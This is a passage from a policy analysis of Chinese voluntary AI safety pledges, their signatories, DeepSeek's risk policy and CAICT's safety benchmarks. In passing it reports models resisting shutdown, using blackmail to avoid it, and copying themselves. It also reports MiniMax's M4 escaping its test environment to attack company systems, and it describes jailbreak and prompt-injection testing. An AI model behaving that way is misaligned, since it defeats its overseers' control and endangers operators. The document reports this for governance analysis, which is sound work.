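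Outsiders can check whether a company has kept the fifth promise, on transparency, because it requires the company to tell the public what its model can do, which fields it suits, where its limits are and what risks it may carry. The Chinese text is stricter here than the English. It has companies "publicly disclose" (*gongkai pilu*) a model's functions and limitations, while the English has them "provide clear information". But the promise sets no deadline and no minimum content, and it allows a company to disclose risks in its service agreement. One sentence there warning that the model can make mistakes would arguably be enough. Companies also promise to disclose their governance measures and be more transparent to "all stakeholders", which could mean the public, business customers or a ministry.

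The sixth promise is to "vigorously advance" frontier safety and security research. In the 2024 version, companies promise to assess the risks of new applications, such as embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines) and agents based on large models. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Companies also promise to share their findings with the public and to develop AI that helps with pressing social problems.

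Papers, data sets and tests that other researchers can repeat would all be good evidence that a company is keeping this promise. But the promise sets no minimum, so one paper a year on any subject the company finds convenient might be enough. The company also has no obligation to apply the results to its own products.

### What changed in July 2025

CAICT's president presented the revised text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. Its English title has "Security and Safety" where the 2024 title had only "Safety", but the Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan*. Most of the edits to the first five promises are also minor changes of wording. For instance, the "database" that users upload became a "knowledge base", and penetration tests now simulate "potential risk scenarios" instead of just "potential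 risks". These edits probably don't require any company to change its practice.

The new preamble lists the members of CnAISDA, led by CAICT, as the pledge's initiators. Those members are institutes, but the promises about service agreements and customers' trade secrets make sense mainly for companies. The "we" of the text therefore covers both the institutes that initiated the pledge and the companies that would have to carry it out. A company's own signature is better evidence of its commitment than the preamble.

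The main change is in the sixth promise. Companies now undertake to assess the risk that people will misuse AI in "frontier fields", and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The promise is broader because it now covers every kind of AI system, and "prevent" is a stronger verb than "assess". But the 2025 text drops the passage on agents and embodied AI, along with the references to bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements. An agent that deletes the wrong files or resists correction may do harm even though nobody has misused it, and none of the 2025 promises clearly covers that case.

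CAICT seems to regard loss of control as a real risk. Its January 2026 report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in up to 84 percent of cases. The drafters may have made the deletion because they wanted general wording that would not become outdated, or because they found it easier to agree on misuse. CAICT's announcement, which Secrss carries above the text, lists international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks among the additions but doesn't mention the deletion.

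The new terms are also undefined. A foreign reader will probably take "high-risk scenarios" to mean biological weapons or attacks on power grids. A Chinese company could just as easily mean hospitals or banks, and it could keep the promise under either reading.

The seventh promise, on international cooperation, is new to the Commitments, but the alliance's 2019 draft already had articles on cross-border exchange, the "intelligence gap" and public education. Companies promise to take part in global dialogues, share their experience of identifying and controlling risks, teach the public about AI and help narrow the gap between people with and without the technology. They can show they have done most of this by pointing to conference programmes and training courses, but these are little evidence of how safe their models are. Shared test methods would be more useful, because developers elsewhere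 could try them.

CAICT also announced that it would work with the signatories through disclosure and "test verification" (*ceshi yanzheng*). Test verification appears only in the announcement. A company that signs the Framework promises to test its own models, but doesn't promise to let CAICT test them.

### Four pacts on AI agents in 2026

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed AI agent safety commitments under the AIIA's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Concordia AI doesn't give the wording, so its account doesn't show whether the alliance restored the language on uncontrollable systems that it had dropped the previous summer.

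Demand for such rules grew quickly over the following weeks as OpenClaw spread through China. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets a language model run commands, open files and control a web browser on someone's computer. The AIIA's safety governance committee responded with a deployment guide (中国人工智能产业发展联盟, 2026). In it, the committee asks for trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risks, and provides a self-check for each stage from installation to removal. The guide is only advice and nobody signs it, but a company can work through its checklist item by item, which it can't do with most of the pledges.

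The Internet Society of China released the next pact, on agents and personal information, on 13 July. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026), which calls the society the "China Internet Association", lists Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine (ByteDance's cloud business) and 27 others as the first signatories. 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026) also gives a total of 31. Officials from MIIT and the state market regulator attended the launch. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said there that companies have to control risks at every step, including when they collect, store and process data, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026).

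It makes sense for an agent pact to cover personal data, because an agent may read a message in one app and act on it in another. A log of what the agent read and where it sent the information would be good evidence that a company had kept its promise. 雷峰网 credits the pact with filling a gap in the rules for agents. That gives the pact too much credit, because the AIIA's commitments were already five months old and three government bodies had issued a policy on agents in May.

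The pact on agent payments is narrower and firmer. The Payment and Clearing Association of China published it on 24 August under the guidance of the central bank, and Xinhua's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026) describes its main terms. Members pledge to explore a "know your agent" check modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. They also pledge to agree with each user on what the agent may do, limit transaction sizes, and give the user a convenient way to switch the function off. The pact bars exclusive deals, forced bundling and subsidies that restrict users' choice.

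Before a member launches an application in which agents start payments on their own, it should also report to the association, evaluate the application's safety and ethics, and set up human support and a way to roll back the system. The pact addresses the association's members as a group, and Xinhua gives no separate number of signatories. These terms may be so concrete partly because money is easier to limit than dangerous knowledge, and the central bank's involvement probably helped too.

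The broadest of the four pacts appeared at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting, and 20 founding organisations wrote and released the text, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026). One of the 20, CAICT, is not a company. 快科技 names 18 of the founders, including the phone makers Huawei, Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, and the security firms 360, Qi'anxin and Sangfor.

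On 8 May, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their *Implementation Opinions* on agents (马 2026, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*), which called for stronger self-discipline. The industry's convention followed, and its founders present it as a way to carry out that call.

Four of the convention's eight measures deal with trust between agents, security, governance and users' rights. The other four are mainly about growth: shared infrastructure, interoperability, the use of agents in industry and wide access to the technology. 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026) quotes two of these growth measures at length, and a company could carry out both well without contributing to safety. The founders pledge to develop ways for agents to register and find one another, and to build agents into existing production systems while steadily lowering the cost.

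The security measure has more substance. 崔 quotes it in the Science and Technology Daily article *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Companies commit to forward-looking risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and a circuit-breaker (*rongduan*) for abnormal cases. They also pledge to share information about risks and respond to them jointly. The dangers include agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or go out of control (*shikong*), which brings back the concern missing from the 2025 Framework. The wording is loosest on supply chains, where companies only "strive to ensure" (*nuli baozhang*) that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources.

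An outsider could ask for a demonstration of the circuit-breaker, with a record of what triggers it and how fast it works. A Siemens cybersecurity executive whom 崔 interviewed suggests further questions: whether someone has verified the agent's identity, whether its purpose and permissions are clear, and who is responsible for supervising it and stepping in. It is too early to judge some of the other measures. CAICT's vice-president, Ao Li, told 崔 that connections between agents from different companies and platforms were still in technical trials.

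The founders agreed to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, according to 快科技's Chinese account, which relays CAICT's announcement. In that account, nobody gains a right to inspect how a company develops its agents. English coverage can make the convention sound stricter than it is. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) says the founders agreed to subject their "development pipelines" to oversight by industry associations and the public.

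### Rewriting the testing promise

The promise to test models before release matters most for severe risks, and it would not take many words to make it checkable. One possible version:

> Before we release a model, and before any update that changes its weights, tools or safeguards, a team that does not report to the product's managers will red-team that version. The team will test at least for leaks of personal data, help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and resistance to human control. Before testing begins, we will publish the highest attack success rate we will accept for each danger. If the model exceeds any of these limits, we will hold it back until a new test shows we have fixed the problem. On the day of release, we will publish the version number, the test dates, the number of attacks and the share that succeeded.

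A journalist could check much of this in an afternoon, including whether the version in the report matches the one on sale and whether the test dates precede the launch. A researcher could also repeat some of the attacks. The company could still cheat by choosing weak attacks or a lenient limit, but both choices would be visible, and competitors would have a reason to point them out.

Companies could publish imperfect test results with some explanation, as CAICT does. Its report gives hallucination rates from its own tests, above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for models that also handle images or sound. There are serious objections to publishing such figures. According to the report, the industry has no agreed test methods, data sets or metrics, so results from different organisations are hard to compare, and risks such as hallucination and bias are hard to measure in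 a standard way. A metric adopted too early could also reward companies for improving the wrong thing. But readers could at least follow one company's results from one model to the next.

Publishing successful attack prompts can also help attackers, which is a reason to keep them confidential, perhaps sharing them with CAICT. That risk hardly justifies withholding the date of a test.

The bigger obstacle is that fewer companies would sign a precise pledge. An alliance may sensibly prefer a loose promise from 17 developers to a precise one from three, especially if it hopes to tighten the wording later. Such an alliance could start by asking for the version number and the test dates. Companies could publish these with almost no effort, and a general statement of commitment to red-teaming would no longer be enough.

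### What the texts leave out

None of the three general texts, from 2019, 2024 and 2025, sets a numerical threshold that models must meet. Singer suggests that the 2024 Commitments lack red lines because these could have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. The technical difficulty of measuring risk may be an equally important reason. Members of the payments association do have to limit transactions, but Xinhua's report gives no amounts.

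No company promises to withhold a model. Companies that sign the Commitments agree to set a risk baseline, but the text doesn't specify what happens if a model fails to meet it. The circuit-breaker in the Wuzhen convention is for agents that misbehave after the company has released them.

The general texts contain no penalties either, not even mild ones such as a public reprimand or removal from the list of signatories. Companies that sign the Commitments accept the "oversight of all stakeholders", but the Commitments give stakeholders no right to see documents and no procedure for complaints. Published accounts of the 2026 pacts mention no penalties.

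No text provides for an outside auditor. The 2019 draft calls for the industry to build up supervision mechanisms over time, but the later general texts do not. The payments pact comes closest to outside review, because it says members should notify the association before launching agents that can start payments on their own. However, the member carries out the evaluation, and Xinhua's account does not mention any power for the association to stop the launch.

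## Who signed, and what companies have reported

Seventeen companies signed the 2024 Commitments on 24 December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. CAICT then asked the signatories how they were carrying out the commitments, but published only short summaries of common practices. The most detailed safety information now comes from the companies themselves, and most of it appeared in the second half of 2026.

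### The signatories of 2024 and 2025

The English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's text lists the companies by their legal names, some of them translated word for word. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", so a search for its usual name finds nothing. 01.AI is listed as "Beijing Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* uses the familiar names for all three. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also counts DeepSeek among the 17, so there is no serious doubt that it signed the first text.

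| Type of company | First signatories, December 2024 | Added by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent | None |
| Language-model start-ups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) | None |
| Older AI companies | 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | None |
| State telecoms | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary | None |
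| Security companies | 360 | Qi'anxin, Sangfor |
| Phone and network equipment makers | None | Honor, Vivo, ZTE |

The signatories' legal names matter because the Commitments don't specify whether a signature also binds a parent company or its other subsidiaries. ByteDance signed through Volcano Engine, its cloud business, so it is unclear whether the Commitments cover ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. China Telecom signed only through its AI subsidiary, whereas China Mobile signed as a group.

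Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference, the annual event in Shanghai where CAICT presented the revised pledge, lists the five new signatories. These companies could affect how people use AI, since a phone maker decides what an assistant may do on the phone. They lengthened the list by almost a third, but none of them is known mainly for developing large models.

Two leading developers, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and StepFun, did not sign the Commitments. Neither did China Unicom, the third big state telecom operator. Xiaomi and Meituan did not sign either, although Xiaomi later helped to found the Wuzhen convention on agents and Meituan was among the first signatories of the July 2026 pact on personal data, according to 凤凰网科技. The list includes only companies that accepted, so it does not show whether an absent company refused or was never invited.

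No later count is higher than 22. In February 2026, China Daily reported that the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, referred to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. That figure probably comes from the original list.

The newer pledges have their own signatories, so a company that signed one pledge may not have signed the others. At least nine of the 22 companies also helped to found the Wuzhen convention, but 快科技 does not name DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or MiniMax among the founders. *AI Safety in China #26* doesn't name the companies that signed the AIIA's agent commitments.

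China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that ten of the pledge's first 17 signatories had contributed to the national standards for generative AI security that took effect in November 2025. Parts of the pledge were probably already familiar to those companies.

### What CAICT asked for and what it published

CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March 2025 to report, less than twelve weeks after they signed. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked how they had organised their safety teams and which data sets they used to evaluate safety. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents describe the dangerous capabilities that these American companies test for and the safeguards they intend to apply when a model reaches those capabilities.

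CAICT asked for more than the companies had promised. A company can keep the Commitments by having a team and testing its models, but CAICT asked companies to explain who was on the team and what the tests consisted of. Answering was also voluntary, and in its account Concordia AI doesn't mention any consequence for a company that ignored the request.

In July 2025, CAICT and the AIIA launched a website for the pledge. It briefly summarizes 43 common practices that companies reported for carrying out the six promises of 2024. Concordia AI called the disclosures "relatively generic" because they didn't detail what individual companies were doing.

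If each of the first 17 companies had described one practice for each of the six promises, CAICT would have had 102 answers. The summaries contain 43 entries, so CAICT must have merged similar answers, left some out or received fewer than 102. Readers cannot tell which, because Concordia AI's account does not include the number of companies that replied. CAICT could publish that number without revealing anything confidential.

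Publishing only summaries is a defensible choice. CAICT's stated aim was to collect good practices that could guide the industry, and a start-up hiring its first safety engineer could use a list of 43 practices as a checklist. Companies may also tell CAICT more about their weaknesses if they know competitors won't read their answers.

The signatories also accepted oversight by society at large, but nobody outside CAICT can exercise it with only a list of common practices. If the list includes red-teaming before release, for example, a customer still can't find out whether Baidu does it. CAICT presumably knows much more, since it has the original answers. It could publish a table with a row for each company and a column for each promise, showing which companies had reported something and linking to any public document.

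CAICT's assessment was more favorable than Concordia AI's. In an announcement reproduced by Secrss, CAICT said that foreign participants at the conference highly praised what the companies had done and achieved under the pledge. It didn't name the participants or the practices they admired. This praise is weak evidence, especially since the guests had probably seen the same summaries as everyone else.

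### The dispute over DeepSeek

In October 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that some key companies were missing from the second round of commitments, and that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". If true, this would be important because DeepSeek was by then the best-known Chinese developer abroad, and would have declined to renew a promise made only seven months before the new text came out.

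A reader replied that the article was highly misleading. The reader said the supposed second round was only the AIIA's plan for further work, so no company had signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the original pledge, and linked to CAICT's website.

CnAISDA's member institutes initiated the 2025 Framework, and the version on Secrss doesn't list any companies. CAICT's announcement mentions the "signing companies" but doesn't name them. If no company signed the Framework separately, DeepSeek's absence isn't significant, because Alibaba and Tencent were absent too.

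The Framework consists of seven promises that its initiators adopt as a code of conduct, and is not a work plan. The plan for further work is a single sentence in CAICT's announcement.

Concordia AI found five new names on the website "joining the original group of 17", which makes 22 with DeepSeek included. This also counts against the claim that DeepSeek had dropped out, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek agreed to the new text. CAICT may have carried over the names from 2024 without asking anyone to accept the revised sixth promise or the new seventh one.

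Most likely, DeepSeek remained a signatory of the 2024 Commitments and nobody collected new signatures in July 2025. Singer and colleagues may have meant a different list, such as the companies that appeared at the launch. Until someone produces that list, it seems wrong to say that DeepSeek withdrew and premature to say that it made the promise on international cooperation.

The most useful record for settling the matter would be CAICT's message to the companies about the 2025 text, because a missing name is significant only if CAICT had asked for signatures. A dated copy of the website from summer 2025 would show which text the 22 names belonged to. A brief statement from DeepSeek could also settle the matter. Checking the reader's other claim would require an entry on the website that names DeepSeek and describes something it had done.

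In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing were unknown, and DeepSeek could not be reached for comment. Experts told the press that Chinese companies keep such findings private partly because the authorities are watchful and bad news could hurt market confidence. If the report was right, DeepSeek was doing some of the work it had promised, but the public had no way to confirm it.

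### DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, nearly two years after signing the Commitments, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic risk", its term for the severe risks that others call frontier risks. The summary describes how the company decides whether to release a model, and is much more open than an earlier document. That document explained the basic principles and training of DeepSeek's models, mainly to help users understand the product and avoid misusing it.

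According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek's risk management policy is an internal framework that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. A model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to poses a different problem from one that deceives them unprompted.

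The policy treats open weights separately from DeepSeek's website and API because the filters on its servers don't come with the weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that when DeepSeek plans to open a model, it therefore tests the model without those filters in all four areas of risk.

The company then assigns the model to one of three tiers in each area. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets them out:

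- **L1:** The model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model available. DeepSeek may release the weights once the model has passed the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, but not the best models that companies offer only through controlled channels. DeepSeek has to analyse the risk against its red lines, apply safeguards and get approval from its new ethics committee.
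- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the best models of any kind. DeepSeek may release the weights only if a sufficient safety margin remains between the remaining risk and the red line, and it must keep a written internal record of this. The committee has to approve these releases as well.

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. This goes further than the AIIA's pledges, in which no company promises to withhold a model.

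The tiers depend on what competitors have released, so they are less strict than they may look. If a rival publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without being any safer. This is partly reasonable, because releasing a model adds little risk when people can already download an equally capable one. But if several companies followed the same rule, each release would raise the level of risk accepted for the next, and no single company would feel responsible for the overall increase.

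The stricter tiers may not have applied to any recent model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested. If DeepSeek's own tests agreed, the model would be in L1 and not need the committee's approval.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may invite outside experts if it sees a need. Such a committee will know the models well, but most of its members will also depend on the company's success, and the record of the safety margin stays inside the company. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will strictly enforce their self-written commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

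DeepSeek also commissioned and paid for the November assessment. Concordia AI says that it designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and that the two agreed on the fee in advance. The published results identify an exact model version, which CAICT's summaries of common practices do not. But the results appeared in late November and the version number suggests the model dates from mid-August, so they don't prove that DeepSeek tested the model before release. Because DeepSeek paid for the assessment, readers have reason to look for a second opinion when Concordia AI writes about DeepSeek.

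### Staged releases and a new department at ByteDance

Other developers tightened their practices in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, ByteDance set up a safety department in mid-October, and Moonshot AI curbed the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi at the end of October. In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in steps, for example by offering it through its own service before publishing the weights. This gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw or change the model.

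ByteDance's department fits the first promise of the Commitments, to set up a safety team. It is unclear from the outside whether the department covers Doubao as well as the cloud business that signed the pledge.

*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4, its 2.7-trillion-parameter model. The company plans to offer them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions that meet its compliance conditions. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. It had also chained vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences.

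MiniMax described a dangerous capability in a particular model and what it had done in response, which is roughly the kind of disclosure that the fifth and sixth promises call for. It also had a commercial reason to advertise M4's power, so the account is partly a sales pitch. Ma's article appeared in the state-run Global Times, which presents the new restrictions as a sign of responsibility and criticises foreign concern about Chinese open models as hype. Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly announced new restrictions too.

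### The missing link to the pledges

None of the press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions the 2024 Commitments, the 2025 Framework or the AIIA. Ma's report on MiniMax and the others doesn't mention them either. It quotes a Beijing researcher who calls the tighter rules "self-initiated".

Moonshot AI signed neither of the first lists, yet it curbed its models' cyber abilities in the same season as several signatories. This shows that companies had reasons to act other than the pledge, though one case can't prove that the pledge made no difference.

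There were many such reasons in 2026. The models had become more dangerous, as MiniMax found on its own network. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its safety framework. 刘 compares DeepSeek's policy with recent moves by OpenAI, which had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic, which had postponed training its next model. The regulators' warnings may have mattered most. After the 2026 World AI Conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

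The pledge may still have influenced DeepSeek's policy indirectly. In early 2025, CAICT pointed the signatories to the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, and DeepSeek eventually wrote something similar, with named dangers, tests and conditions for release. CAICT's request may have started a discussion inside the company that only much later produced a document. A reference to the Commitments in DeepSeek's full policy would be good evidence of this, as would a note from DeepSeek submitting the policy to CAICT as its report. Without either, CAICT deserves credit for asking the right question early, but DeepSeek's policy should not be attributed to the pledge.

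### How often companies publish safety results

Chinese developers still rarely publish safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story on the study. Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

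Seven of the nine developers signed the Commitments: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Moonshot AI and StepFun did not sign. The 3.6 percent figure does not measure how often signatories keep their promises, because the review starts more than three years before the pledge and counts minor updates the same as flagship models. The signatories also promised to test their models and explain the models' limitations, but not to publish test scores, and they may have run tests in private. A fairer measure would cover only the signatories' major releases since January 2025 and give a separate figure for each company.

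Still, the share with results at launch is so low that those adjustments would have to raise it a great deal before most users could check a model's safety when they started using it. The figure also stops just before the many disclosures of autumn 2026, so it may be somewhat out of date.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies instead of releases. A panel of seven experts graded nine developers from several countries on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Three of them are Chinese, and all three signed the Commitments:

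| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |

None of the three companies had a published safety framework at the time. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than any safety leadership of their own. Alibaba Cloud earned some credit for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for having safety staff both in the team that builds Qwen and in a separate security team. Of the three, only Zhipu AI answered the institute's survey.

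Companies get no credit in the index for signing the AIIA's pledge. Its indicators on voluntary commitments include the Seoul Commitments and the European Union's code of practice, but not the Chinese texts. That may be a little unfair to companies whose main public promise was to a domestic body. The omission probably makes little difference to the grades, because the institute looks mainly for published evidence, and the AIIA's signatories had produced very little of it by June.

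The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F before the company published its risk policy. The institute had advised DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework and its governance structure, and to set up a whistleblower policy. DeepSeek has since published a summary of its framework and described the committee in charge of it.

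## How member companies' models are tested

CAICT has tested many more Chinese models than appear in the few published safety results. By March 2024 it had evaluated over 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Those evaluations covered areas from model capabilities to product maturity. CAICT tests safety with the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched in April 2024 with the AIIA's safety governance committee and later built into Fangsheng, its general testing platform.

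### From registration to score

A round of testing begins when CAICT calls for models and companies register them. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, the 2026 schedule has CAICT testing models in June and July, then issuing certificates and publishing results. Taking part is voluntary, even for companies that signed the Commitments. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that, according to experts, companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps persuade customers.

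CAICT can test some models without the developer's help, because anyone can download and run a model with open weights. The first round of the benchmark included Llama 2 from the American company Meta, which probably never registered it. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights therefore can't be sure of keeping a weak model out of the benchmark.

The questions come from a bank that held 400,000 items in 2024, all in Chinese and some with images or video. By January 2026 it had grown to more than a million, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance. The testers also use over 20 attack methods. These include jailbreaks, which word a forbidden request so that the model breaks its rules, and prompt injections, which hide an instruction in text the model is supposed to process.

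The 2024 questions fall under three headings. Data security covers personal privacy and company secrets. Social ethics includes bias, insults, health, and public order and morality. "Bottom lines and red lines" covers politically sensitive and illegal content, so part of a model's score reflects how well it follows Chinese censorship rules.

The ethics heading also has a section on "AI consciousness", which tests for "anti-human inclinations" and *quanli suqiu*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the second term as "appeals for rights", but CAICT may have meant "appeals for power". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" are pronounced the same and differ by one written character, CAICT's chart contained two obvious typing errors elsewhere, and an earlier issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *Abandoned?*, has "Appeal for power". The difference matters because a chatbot that seeks power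 could be an early sign of loss of control, while one that asks for legal rights is mostly a curiosity.

CAICT gave each model two scores in the first round. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score adds the share it refuses to answer. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly would get a Responsibility Score of 70 percent and a Safety Score of 90 percent. A model that refused everything would get a perfect Safety Score and a Responsibility Score of zero, so the two scores are best read together.

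### The first rounds in 2024

CAICT tested eight models in the first quarter of 2024: Llama 2, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu AI's ChatGLM3, BAAI's AquilaChat2, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM, and models from 360, Baichuan and SenseTime. It asked 7,343 questions in 12 categories, using less than 2 percent of the question bank. Most of the categories dealt with bias, private information, intellectual property, or offensive and violent content. Only two, dangerous chemicals and anti-human tendencies, came close to frontier risks.

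CAICT named the models but published the scores without saying which model each belonged to. Even named scores would have needed careful interpretation, because the models ranged from 6 billion to 72 billion parameters. A bad result for the smallest, ChatGLM3, wouldn't have shown much about Zhipu AI's larger models.

Wei Kai told a forum in July 2024 that the second-quarter round of testing focused on red lines and social ethics, according to Concordia AI (2024). In the last quarter, CAICT tried prompt injection and other attacks on seven language models and nine multimodal models, which also handle images.

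When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, CAICT was still releasing results for its benchmark every quarter. The testing group SuperCLUE had last added models to its safety benchmark in January 2024, and Flames, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

### Hallucination and code in 2025

The published results covered fewer subjects in 2025. The first-quarter update covered only hallucination, meaning false or unsupported output. CAICT's report distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict reliable outside sources, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict the user's request or an earlier part of the conversation. All 15 models in the results relayed by ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* had hallucination rates above 10 percent, and the rates varied widely.

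The benchmark's range of subjects had narrowed, but a security test of coding models that CAICT released in July 2025 went deeper than most of the earlier tests. Ding had missed this test when he first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, and he later corrected himself.

To build the test set, CAICT took code from real open-source projects, turned it into risky samples and combined these with attack prompts. The set has more than 15,000 items covering nine programming languages, 14 types of task and 13 attack methods. CAICT then tested 15 open-source models: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Zhipu AI and two models from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

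The full results came out in November 2025, and Concordia AI summarised them. Non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

The same CAICT publication rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term. In 2025, CAICT mostly relied on other people's experiments to assess such risks. For example, its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025) cites a Fudan University team that tested 32 Chinese and foreign models and found that 11 could copy themselves.

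### Version 2.0 and the first agent results

CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, this version kept the older tests of content, resistance to attack and applications, and added three areas. The first, frontier safety, covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The second, scenario safety, covers particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport. The third covers agents and the platforms they run on.

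CAICT's January report already describes this framework, dates it to 2025 and counts five dimensions, presumably because it treats agents as a kind of application. The call for the 2026 tests uses five different categories, based on what a company wants tested: a model, a development platform, an application, a security tool that uses AI, or infrastructure. A company could therefore earn a 2026 certificate for a phone's AI features without any test for deception or loss of control.

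The first results from the new areas were for on-device agents, which run on a user's own phone or computer. In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT found that these agents rarely generated harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. An agent may decline to write an insult and still delete someone's files when told to, so a good score on the older content tests is a poor guide to how it will act.

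The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework. Those Ding selected from the list include the security of coding models, smartphones and development platforms, automated tests involving agents, and a measurement of autonomy in AI coding. None of these has deception, loss of control or help with weapons in its name, but Ding did not include every test on the list. In spring 2026, Concordia AI said it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier and sector risks and publish the results.

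Version 2.0 is good evidence of what CAICT now considers worth testing. To tell whether the frontier part is in use, readers would need a published round under that heading that gives the number of models, the kinds of question and the scores, not just a certificate that mentions the benchmark's name.

### What anonymous scores are good for

When scores are published anonymously, the tested company and CAICT still know whose they are. The company can see which attacks worked and fix its model, and CAICT can tell the ministry which developers did poorly. Other readers can learn about the industry as a whole, for instance that coding models refuse too few malicious requests.

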